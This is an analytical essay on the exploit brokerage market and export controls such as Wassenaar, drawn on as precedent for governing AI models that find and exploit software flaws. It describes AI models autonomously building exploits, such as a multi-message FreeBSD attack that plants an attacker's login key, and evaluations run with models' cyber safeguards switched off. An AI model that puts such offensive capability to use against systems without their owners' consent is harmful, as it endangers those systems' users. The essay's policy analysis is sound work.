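# Lessons from the exploit brokerage market for controlling AI offensive cyber capability

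## Software flaws, exploits and the AI systems that now find them

An exploit broker is a firm that buys secret ways of breaking into software from the people who discover them and resells them, mostly to governments. Brokers belong to a wider private trade that includes spyware vendors, which sell governments complete surveillance products. For a little over a decade, governments have tried to restrain this trade with export controls, blacklists, sanctions, lawsuits and voluntary codes, while remaining its main customers. AI models became a second source of exploits in 2026, when they became able to find and exploit software flaws with little or no human help. Officials responded with some of the instruments they had already tried on the older trade, including an American export order in June. The exploit trade is the closest precedent for that effort, though not an exact one.

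### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. For example, WinRAR, a popular program for compressing and extracting files, had a path traversal flaw (CVE-2025-8088), which meant that a malicious archive could write a file outside the folder the user had picked, such as into a folder from which the computer starts programs automatically.

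Attackers can use a flaw only after somebody finds it and writes an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of it. Somebody had apparently done this for WinRAR by July 2025, when, according to Google's threat researchers, a seller using the alias "zeroplayer" advertised a WinRAR exploit (Decipher, *cybercrime and apt groups exploiting winrar bug*, 2026). A flaw is called a zero-day as long as the vendor does not know about it, and people use the same word for an exploit that relies on such a flaw. Because no patch exists for a zero-day, even a fully updated machine has no specific defence against it.

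Sometimes a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it only after a fix is released or a deadline passes, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Attacks that exploit a secret flaw may also expose it. Investigators recover malicious files from a victim's machine, use them to identify the flaw, and tell the vendor.

The vendor then writes a patch, and the zero-day becomes an n-day, a vulnerability that the vendor or the public knows about but that attackers can still exploit on any system whose owner has not installed the fix. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical report from the AI company Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch points to the flaw. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update, see what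 changed, and build an exploit for systems that have not been updated.

Many WinRAR users were slow to install the patch. SecurityWeek reported that criminals kept using the flaw after the patch was available, against targets in Indonesia, hotels and travel firms (especially in Latin America), and online banking customers in Brazil.

Organisations sometimes have good reason to patch late. A hospital or a water utility, for example, often cannot take its systems offline to update them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy briefing from spring 2026, reproduces a 2024 survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment applied patches monthly or more often. About half of the respondents cited a lack of staff or expertise, and about half feared downtime. (A security vendor ran the survey, which had 150 respondents, and industrial plants are presumably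 slower to patch than most organisations.) Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. The same briefing gives the average time from a flaw's publication to its confirmed exploitation as 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. If those averages group flaws by year of publication, they overstate the fall, because a flaw published in early 2026 could only be counted if it was exploited quickly, while one from 2018 has had years to be exploited. Still, even a gap of days would matter when patches take months to install.

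An exploit keeps much of its usefulness after the flaw becomes public, so a control that covers only secret flaws does not address a large part of the harm.

### Where a finder can take a flaw

Someone who finds a serious flaw has roughly three kinds of potential buyer. The vendor may pay a bounty for a private report so that it can fix the flaw. A broker, or a government buying directly, may buy the flaw in order to use it, and so may a criminal. The flaw loses much of its value to these other buyers once the vendor learns of it.

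IAPS judges that the financial incentives favour selling high-risk vulnerabilities to brokers, criminals or states over reporting them to the vendor. That incentive is strongest for open-source software, whose maintainers often offer a small bounty or none, even though millions of other products include their code. On the criminal side, ThaiCERT's *WinRAR Vulnerability CVE-2025-8088 Continues to Be Actively Exploited by Hackers* puts zeroplayer's asking prices at $80,000 to $300,000, though these don't show what, if anything, buyers paid. The range probably covers the seller's whole list, which included zero-days for Microsoft Office, Windows and corporate VPN software as well as WinRAR.

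The same exploit can serve police, spies and criminals, with or without a warrant, because it supplies only access. What happens next depends on the software the attacker installs, which is easy to swap.

Attacks on iPhones in 2025 and 2026 show how widely one hacking tool can spread. The tool was an exploit chain, which combines several exploits to take over a device because a single flaw rarely gets through all of a modern phone's defences. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that multiple commercial surveillance vendors and suspected state-backed groups used the chain in separate campaigns from November 2025. It combined six zero-days, according to *DarkSword*, a post from the same team. One group lured users in Saudi Arabia to a decoy site made to look like Snapchat. PARS Defense, in Turkey, began using the chain soon after, and another group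 used it between December and March. Use of the WinRAR flaw spread even more widely, and state-backed hackers and ordinary thieves exploited it at the same time.

A regulator who examined the DarkSword code could tell what it did to an iPhone, but not whether its next user would be a police force. Controls therefore have to apply to sellers, buyers and uses, which are much harder to observe than code.

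### What AI systems can do now

Finding software flaws used to take scarce experts a lot of time. According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reported finds numbered in the single or double digits through most of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held the model back from general release and first gave it to a limited group of defenders through Project Glasswing.

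Carlini and colleagues used a simple method. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started the model as a coding agent, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting bug. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, reading the code, running the program and testing for suspected bugs. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

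In one case, the model found and exploited a flaw that had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied data from an incoming network message into a 96-byte space, but checked only that the data was shorter than 400 bytes. An attacker could therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and so control what the server did next. The model's attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but each message had room for only 200, so the model split the attack across six successive messages. The last message added the attacker's key to the list of keys that allow login as administrator. The work took several hours, and no human took part after the initial request.

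Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than the previous model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, though the target was a JavaScript shell rather than a whole browser. Mythos Preview also picked 40 flaws that looked exploitable from a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws (n-days), and more than half of its attempts on those gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Users needed little skill to get these results. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

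The cost of finding a particular flaw is hard to state because nobody can know in advance which run will find it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit.

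More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when Anthropic published, partly because human experts were checking the most severe reports before sending them to maintainers.

Eight months later, a different developer's models passed a harder test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and work through from start to finish. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range named The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That range was a small, weakly defended company network with a planted weakness. The range's successor, Zero Energy, is a hardened network with no planted weakness. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence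 agency, reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

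The conditions matter a good deal for what one may conclude:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in the public product.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test gives no information on whether a model could stay hidden from one.
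- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

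The security firm Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could find zero-days in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class, "Elite".

Attackers' use of AI has lagged behind what the best models can do. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that AI was mostly making familiar attacks faster and cheaper. In one of its examples, a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, one operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to do far more than would have been possible alone, but still directed every stage.

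By autumn the volume of patches had risen. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November the NCSC's chief executive pointed to vendors fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and to more than a thousand Linux kernel patches in one month, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the attackers relied largely on freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. These attacks support the CSIS argument about novelty but make it a much weaker reason for calm.

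### Four questions for judging a control

Police, spies, criminals and defenders all want exploits and capable models. A control on either can succeed in one respect and fail in another, which a single verdict of "it worked" tends to hide. Four questions help to assess these effects separately.

1. Did the control reduce supply? Supply here means the working exploits, or the models able to produce them, that exist for anyone to obtain. Sellers keep their business secret, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as a change in prices or a firm that closes.
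2. Did it change who could buy? A blacklist might leave the number of exploits exactly as it was and still shut out some customers, or merely send them to another seller.
3. Did capability leak anyway? Thieves, careless employees and resellers can all carry an exploit past a control. So can rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already holds in secret, which should become more common as more people run capable models. With AI there is also the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
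4. What did it cost defenders? People who protect software write exploits too. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as harmless from reading the code, because a standard protection normally stops that kind of attack. Only when the model built a working exploit did they learn that the protection was missing at that spot. A rule that makes exploits harder to write, or to send to a colleague abroad, can leave a flaw like that one at the bottom of somebody's repair list.

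## Exploit brokers and the value of a secret flaw

If a seller shows a buyer an exploit before payment, the buyer can copy the code and refuse to pay. A buyer who pays first may find that the exploit doesn't work, or that the seller has already sold it to several others. Going to court would help neither much, because a public case could expose the flaw. The trade therefore depends on trust and carefully chosen contract terms.

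Most of what outsiders know about those terms comes from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor whose emails an intruder published in July 2015. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails to trace the company's dealings with its exploit suppliers.

### How a sale works

In October 2013 a Russian freelancer, Vitaliy Toropov, offered Hacking Team exploits for Adobe Flash, a browser plug-in. The company had three days to test whether the first exploit worked on the software he had listed. It offered to fly him to Milan, but he let the company do the test without him, which meant handing a working exploit to strangers before they had paid. The price was $45,000, in monthly instalments of $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000. If Adobe had patched the flaw before the last instalment, Hacking Team could have stopped paying.

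For his third sale, in April 2015, Toropov wanted the whole $39,000 at once and promised a replacement if Adobe patched the flaw within two months. Hacking Team insisted on instalments. Adobe patched the flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied another exploit for free.

Terms like these seem to have been common. The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018) describes the same pattern, with half the price paid up front and the rest in two equal later payments, each due only if the flaw is still secret. Netragard, an American broker, split payments the same way for anything above $40,000.

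Buyers also had to check exactly what they were buying. Hacking Team negotiated Netragard down from $100,000 to $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit, then found in testing that it failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1, which the specification had not included. The developer offered to add it for another $30,000, and Hacking Team apparently declined.

Exclusivity is harder to test. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exploit that he promised to sell to nobody else. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use. If someone else is later found to have an "exclusive" flaw, the seller can say that they discovered it independently. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) notes in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council based on about 30 interviews, that the buyer then has to rely on the seller's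 word.

Criminals trade with fewer precautions. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* that the Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied exploit adverts on underground forums from January to October 2026, and that some deals closed in under six hours. That leaves little time for testing, and the researchers offered no independent confirmation that the advertised exploits worked.

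### What brokers and resellers add

A researcher with a good exploit often doesn't know who would buy it. Government agencies do not advertise for exploits, and many buy only through existing contracts. In the United States, these contracts tend to require security clearances, which foreigners generally cannot hold. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that building one exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months, so a small firm may depend on one or two sales a year. A broker with government contacts can find a buyer faster.

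*Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), an Atlantic Council study of these intermediaries, distinguishes brokers from resellers. A broker usually passes on a single component, such as an exploit. A reseller takes a finished product, often spyware, and adds training, technical support or adaptation to local conditions. Brokers may sell to other brokers, and industry participants told the researchers that each broker adds 10 to 15% to the price.

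A 15% markup per sale cannot explain the largest price gaps. A former official in the White House cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who did not know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Reaching even $750,000 at that markup would take more than 14 resales, and nobody describes chains that long. More likely, an early buyer got the flaw cheaply because the seller didn't know the going rate, and a later buyer did expensive work, such as testing the exploit or combining it with others.

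Final buyers stay secret partly because a government that asks for an exploit against a particular phone or router reveals something about its targets. Some of the sellers DeSombre Bernsen describes had customers who would not say what they wanted, so the sellers worked on exploits nobody bought. Other customers bought a firm's entire catalogue to hide which item they wanted.

Brokers also have a commercial reason to keep buyers and researchers apart, since those who know each other no longer need a broker. Netragard's contract barred Hacking Team from recruiting its exploit developers until a year after the contract ended, and did not require Netragard to name them. Hacking Team looked for developers anyway, and at a 2014 conference in Singapore it met Eugene Ching, who founded a company and worked for Hacking Team for about $60,000 a year plus a bonus.

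Finally, an intermediary can enable a sale that law or politics would otherwise prevent. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, yet Roberts and colleagues report that it acquired Israeli-made surveillance technology in 2018 through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In Mexico, resellers of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware wrote contracts so vague that they concealed both the product and its maker.

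An exploit seller's scruples may limit only whom it sells to directly. Netragard said it sold only to buyers in the United States, but it knowingly supplied Hacking Team through an American company, CICOM USA. Hacking Team's own customers included governments outside the United States.

### Advertised prices and paid prices

The best-known prices in this market are offers. The founders of the French exploit firm Vupen launched Zerodium in 2015. It was the first broker to publish a full price list, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation. Most of the offers below appear in that compilation. The Tor Browser offer comes from The Hacker News' *Zerodium Offers $1 Million for Tor Browser 0-Days* (2017).

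| Date | Broker | Target | Highest advertised payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone, full remote takeover | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | Android, full takeover | $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone, full remote takeover | $1.5 million |
| August 2017 | Zerodium | Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal | $500,000 |
| September 2017 | Zerodium | Tor Browser | $1 million |
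| 2019 | Zerodium | Android, full takeover | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero (Russia) | iPhone or Android, full takeover | $20 million |

Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, announced a $30 million programme in 2024, according to Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* puts the top of the market today at $7 million to $9 million, for an exploit chain that takes over a phone without any action by its owner. That figure excludes Operation Zero's much larger offer. Vlcek's company also sells vulnerability discovery, so it benefits if people believe discovery remains valuable.

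Part of the rise in listed prices is probably real, because phones have become harder to break into. But price lists are also advertisements, and a broker can offer $20 million for an exploit nobody can deliver without ever having to pay.

Records of actual payments are scarcer, and most of the sums are smaller. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux flaw to an American agency for $50,000. The agency had first offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. Another agency had offered $10,000. The FBI paid the firm Azimuth Security $900,000 for the exploit that unlocked the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone in 2016. Operation Zero, which the US Treasury sanctioned in February 2026, paid $1.3 million, or about $160,000 each, for eight exploits that an insider had stolen from an American contractor.

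The compilation cites that last case as proof of how far payments fall short of offers, and states that brokers generally pay 30 to 70% of their advertised maximum. The comparison is weak because the $20 million was for a complete takeover of a modern phone, which the stolen exploits may not have provided, and because a thief has little power to negotiate. The compilation's table of confirmed sales also includes two doubtful deals between Hacking Team and Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, for $95,000 and about $200,000. Tsyrklevich, the compilation's source for both, found no sign that Hacking Team had bought anything from that broker.

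Some sellers charged far more than the brokers' list prices. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports one research firm's claim that its prices were three to five times Zerodium's. This claim is compatible with brokers paying less than they advertise, because Zerodium's list showed what it would pay researchers, while the firm was quoting what it charged its customers.

Zerodium may have closed. PrivacyTools' *Zerodium*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists the company as defunct since 2025 but gives no reason. This is weak evidence, and Roberts and colleagues still wrote about Zerodium in the present tense in March 2026. Even if it has closed, that would not show that the supply of exploits fell, because other brokers were by then offering several times as much for them.

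### How long a secret lasts

A buyer pays for a flaw that the vendor may fix at any time. Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the RAND Corporation, measured that risk with data that outsiders almost never see. A vulnerability research group they call BUSBY gave them information on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the underlying flaws had not become public by 1 March 2016, when the data end.

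In the report, the estimated average life of an exploit after discovery was 6.9 years, based on 127 of the exploits. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. The range of 5.39 to 8.84 years in the report's summary must describe the uncertainty about the average. The summary presents it as the likely life of any given exploit, but the quartiles show that individual lives vary much more widely. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was open made no clear difference to how long an exploit lasted, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

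The researchers then measured how often someone else found and disclosed a flaw that BUSBY was holding. They divided the period into equal windows and calculated the share of flaws lost this way in each. The median share was 5.76% for one-year windows and 0.87% for 90-day windows. When they treated all 14 years as a single window, the share was 40%.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. It looked for flaws that more than one person had found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The first version, from July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery within a year at 15 to 20%, according to Naked Security. A revision in October lowered the overall rate to 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of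 the original disclosure.

The two studies count different things:

- BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws to exploit in secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws, with different methods, from those who intend to publish. Automated testing, for instance, often turns up different flaws from those that a person finds by reading code.
- Herr and colleagues started from flaws that somebody had reported. A flaw that is easy enough for one person to find and report is probably easier than average for a second person to find. Their sample leaves out the flaws that nobody reported, which may include the ones that stay secret longest.
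- Chrome and Android attract a great many researchers, who are often examining the same new code at the same time. That would help to explain why so many rediscoveries came so quickly.

The RAND figures are more relevant to a broker's customer because they describe exploits that someone was holding in secret. But neither dataset includes second finders who also kept the flaw secret, so both studies could understate how often rival governments hold the same flaw. Both also predate AI systems that can search the same code for anyone who asks.

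In a RAND result that is particularly relevant to brokers, exploits from outside parties lasted only 1.4 years on average. The summary does not explain why they were shorter-lived. Outside sellers may have offered the same exploit to other customers, or kept their best work for buyers who paid more. Either would make a purchased exploit worth less than one found in-house.

### What an exploit is worth

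These lifetimes make it possible to estimate what a buyer should pay. Suppose that access to a target is worth *v* a year, that the buyer discounts future benefits at a rate *r*, and that the exploit faces a constant yearly risk *h* of being lost. The chance that it still works after *t* years is then e^(−*ht*), and discounting multiplies the value of that year's access by e^(−*rt*). Adding up all future years gives

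value = *v* / (*r* + *h*).

An average life of 6.9 years means *h* is 1/6.9, or about 0.145. With a discount rate of 10%, the exploit is worth *v* / 0.245, or about 4.1 years' worth of access, compared with 10 years' worth for an exploit that could never be lost.

The formula assumes that an old exploit is as likely to be lost next year as a new one, and RAND's quartiles allow a rough check. With a constant risk and an average life of 6.9 years, a quarter of exploits should be gone after 1.98 years and three quarters after 9.57. RAND's figures are 1.51 and 9.5. The later figure matches almost exactly, though some agreement is to be expected because the 6.9-year average itself came from a constant-risk model. The earlier figure doesn't match as well because the risk is higher at first. The quartiles imply about 19% a year for the first year and a half and about 14% after that. Using those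 two rates lowers the value from 4.1*v* to about 3.9*v*, so the simple formula is good enough for most purposes.

Choosing the right lifetime matters far more. The value falls to about 1.2*v* with the 1.4-year average for exploits from outside parties. A government that pays $1 million for an exploit must value access at about $245,000 a year if it expects the longer life, or about $814,000 a year if it expects the shorter one.

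In RAND's numbers, a constant risk of 0.145 means that about 13.5% of exploits are lost in a year, more than twice the 5.76% that others found and disclosed. Part of the gap may come from flaws that their own finders made public, which RAND also counts as dead. The 5.76% is also a median of yearly rates that varied a good deal between time windows. If rediscovery at 5.76% a year were the only risk, an exploit would be worth about 6.3*v*.

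Paying in instalments seems to protect the buyer mainly against a seller who knows that a patch is coming or who is selling the same exploit to other buyers. At RAND's average rate, only about 2.4% of exploits would be lost within two months of a sale, so holding back half the price for that long looks excessive as insurance against that risk alone.

### Bug bounties against broker prices

Vendors and brokers compete for some of the same researchers. Toropov had reported dozens of flaws since 2011 to two programmes that paid researchers and passed their findings to vendors. His reports dropped sharply towards the end of 2013, around the time he began selling to Hacking Team. Tsyrklevich suggests the two changes may be connected.

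Vendors have trouble matching brokers' top prices. They pay bounties so they can fix flaws, and a fix is worth the same to them however badly a spy agency wants access. Brokers bid with money from customers who want that access, and they can sell a non-exclusive exploit several times. The news site ForkLog described the gap between legal bounties and secret-market prices as widening in 2026.

Still, bounties require much less work from the researcher, who generally doesn't have to write a reliable exploit, let alone a complete chain, and doesn't have to find a secret customer or wait months for the last instalment. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit, not counting any testing by a customer. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, had about 600,000 registered users in 2020. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought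 perhaps thousands of people worldwide could find and exploit zero-days, and only a few hundred could learn to do it well. Bounties can therefore attract a large share of researchers without winning over many of the most skilled.

They can also hurt brokers without outbidding them. If extra searching by bounty hunters doubled the yearly risk of loss from 0.145 to 0.29, an exploit's value would fall from 4.1*v* to about 2.6*v*. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox programmes, measures the value of a bug report by the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw before the vendor's own experts fixed it. By that measure, finding and patching flaws made it harder for attackers to find new ones.

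How much this affects a broker's stock depends on how often the two groups find the same flaws, and RAND's low yearly figure suggests that the overlap was modest. It also depends on whether the vendor fixes similar flaws along with the reported one. Toropov had sold Hacking Team two Flash exploits that relied on very similar flaws. When the company worried that one patch would disable both, he replied that Adobe's security response was very poor and that, in his experience, Adobe never found similar bugs. Adobe fixed the first flaw in April 2015 but missed the second until the stolen emails exposed it that July.

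### How little law applied

The American rules that DeSombre Bernsen describes mostly apply to the government as a buyer, and they differ by what it buys. A single exploit goes through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell the vendor about the flaw or keep it for their own use. A complete spyware product falls under a 2023 executive order that restricts purchases from companies whose products threaten American security or enable abuses abroad. Neither the process nor the order covers a broker who sells a single exploit to a foreign customer.

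For much of this period, the main limit on whom a broker supplied was its own policy, which it could change at will. In March 2015 Netragard's head told Hacking Team that the firm had been "quietly changing our internal customer policies" to work with more international buyers. Criminal law covered the theft of exploits, and Operation Zero was eventually sanctioned, but neither criminal law nor sanctions generally restricted ordinary sales.

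Governments were also slow to mention brokers. Roberts and colleagues point out that the US State Department's 2023 principles on surveillance technology mention vendors but not brokers or resellers. The 2025 code of the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to set rules for the trade, names them but treats them as a single group.

The study recommends that brokers and resellers bidding for government cyber contracts disclose their suppliers, subcontractors, investors and parent companies. It also proposes voluntary certification, with faster licensing for firms that qualify. Government buyers often cannot learn where an exploit came from, and disclosure would give them a better chance of finding out. But it would bind only sellers who want that government's business. Some small firms and foreign researchers cannot meet the contracting rules, so they already reach American customers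 through extra middlemen. Another rule might add more middlemen or send these sellers to a buyer who asks fewer questions.

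## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In December 2013, 41 governments agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement that companies should need a licence to export certain spyware systems. The group was founded in 1996 to promote openness and responsibility in the trade in arms and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The agreement applied export law to a business that had mostly regulated itself, but its wording also covered information that researchers exchange to fix flaws. Governments took four years to correct the wording, and the United States took more than eight to put a version of the controls into force.

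### How the arrangement works

Members of the arrangement keep a list of items that they promise to control. Any member can propose a change, but all must agree to it. The list has no legal force of its own, so each government writes it into national law and decides which licences to grant.

The arrangement now has 42 members, including the United States, Britain, Russia, India and almost every EU country. At least 22 other states, including Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, apply the same list or the EU's version of it, according to *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The study located 43 spyware makers, 25 of them in Israel, Italy and India. All three countries apply the list, so on paper the controls cover much of the industry.

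In practice, a licence requirement restrains exports only where the licensing government wants it to. The broker Operation Zero, for example, is based in Russia, a full member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement's guidelines recommend that members consider human rights when they export conventional weapons, but make no such recommendation for dual-use items, the category that includes spyware.

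The need for consensus also makes the list hard to improve. Members have reportedly found it harder to agree on entries for new technologies since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025, the EU added items to its own list that the international groups had not adopted, which it had never done before.

### What the entry covers

The 2013 text, which Just Security reproduces in part, defines "intrusion software" by two tests. First, someone must have designed or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. Second, the software must do at least one of the following:

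- extract data from a device, or modify data on it
- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

A spyware implant that hides on a phone and copies messages meets the definition. So does an exploit that gets around a phone's memory protections to run an attacker's code. An exploit for the WinRAR flaw might not, because it can write a file to the wrong folder without hiding from anything or defeating any protection.

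The Wassenaar entry covers systems, equipment and software "specially designed or modified" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. It also covers "technology" for developing intrusion software, meaning the technical information needed to write it. It does not require a licence for intrusion software itself.

Access Now, a digital rights group, explained the distinction using the products of Hacking Team and the German vendor FinFisher. The vendor needs no licence for the program that infects a target's phone, but does need one for the products that help a customer use that program, including the software that administers it.

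It makes sense for the entry to cover control systems rather than intrusion software itself. If it covered the software, an antivirus company would need a licence to send a malware sample to a colleague abroad. Read literally, the rule would even apply to a traveller crossing a border with an infected phone. A government customer can hardly run a surveillance operation without the control system, and few people other than vendors and their customers have a reason to move one across a border.

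The control on technology undid much of this care, because a researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how it worked.

### The American proposal and its revision

The EU added the entry to its list in 2014. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published a draft rule in May 2015 and asked for comments. The draft, printed in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), had several strict features:

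- Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada.
- The covered technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".
- BIS would normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities, or with rootkit capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence.
- BIS could require an applicant to hand over source code.

BIS received almost 300 comments. Its later rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), groups the objections into three categories. Commenters argued that the entries were too broad and described the intended targets inaccurately, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, Google and Facebook were among the objectors and also worried about bug bounties and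 sharing threat information.

The companies had a commercial interest in a looser rule, but the draft supports their reading. It listed penetration-testing products, which simulate attacks to test a network's defences, as covered items. American export law also treats sharing controlled technical information with a foreign colleague as an export, even if both work in the same US office. A company with an international security team could therefore have needed licences for its own staff to discuss an exploit.

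BIS abandoned the draft, and American negotiators returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, worked with them on new wording. In December 2017 the arrangement published three changes:

- The phrase "command and control" replaced the broader "operation" of, or "communication with", intrusion software.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it.
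- Software that only delivers basic updates no longer needed a licence.

BIS adopted the revised entry in an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The rule included a licence exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), under which companies can send the listed items to most of the world without applying. The exception does not cover:

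- recipients in countries under the strictest American embargoes
- government bodies in a longer list of countries that raise security concerns, apart from some incident-response work with Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan
- private recipients in some of those countries, including China, unless they are American subsidiaries, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response
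- any recipient, if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

The last exclusion matters most for spyware, because police who bug a suspect's phone do not ask the owner, even when they have a warrant. A vendor that knowingly sells for that purpose therefore has to apply for a licence wherever the customer is. A penetration tester usually doesn't have to apply, because the client has given permission. The technical definition could not separate these two users, since their tools can be the same.

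BIS expected the rule to add only 170 licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. This estimate covers filling in forms but not working out whether one is needed. That work may be considerable, as BIS issued answers to 34 questions about the rule.

### One bug report under successive rules

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's software. She sends the company a description of the flaw, a working exploit, and notes on how the exploit gets past the software's defences. She does not plan to publish any of it.

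Under the 2015 draft, the notes would probably have needed a licence, because they were unpublished technology for developing intrusion software. BIS might also have refused the licence by default, because the exploit was a zero-day. She could have avoided the rule by publishing everything, since American export controls do not apply to published information. But that would have given attackers the exploit before the company had a fix.

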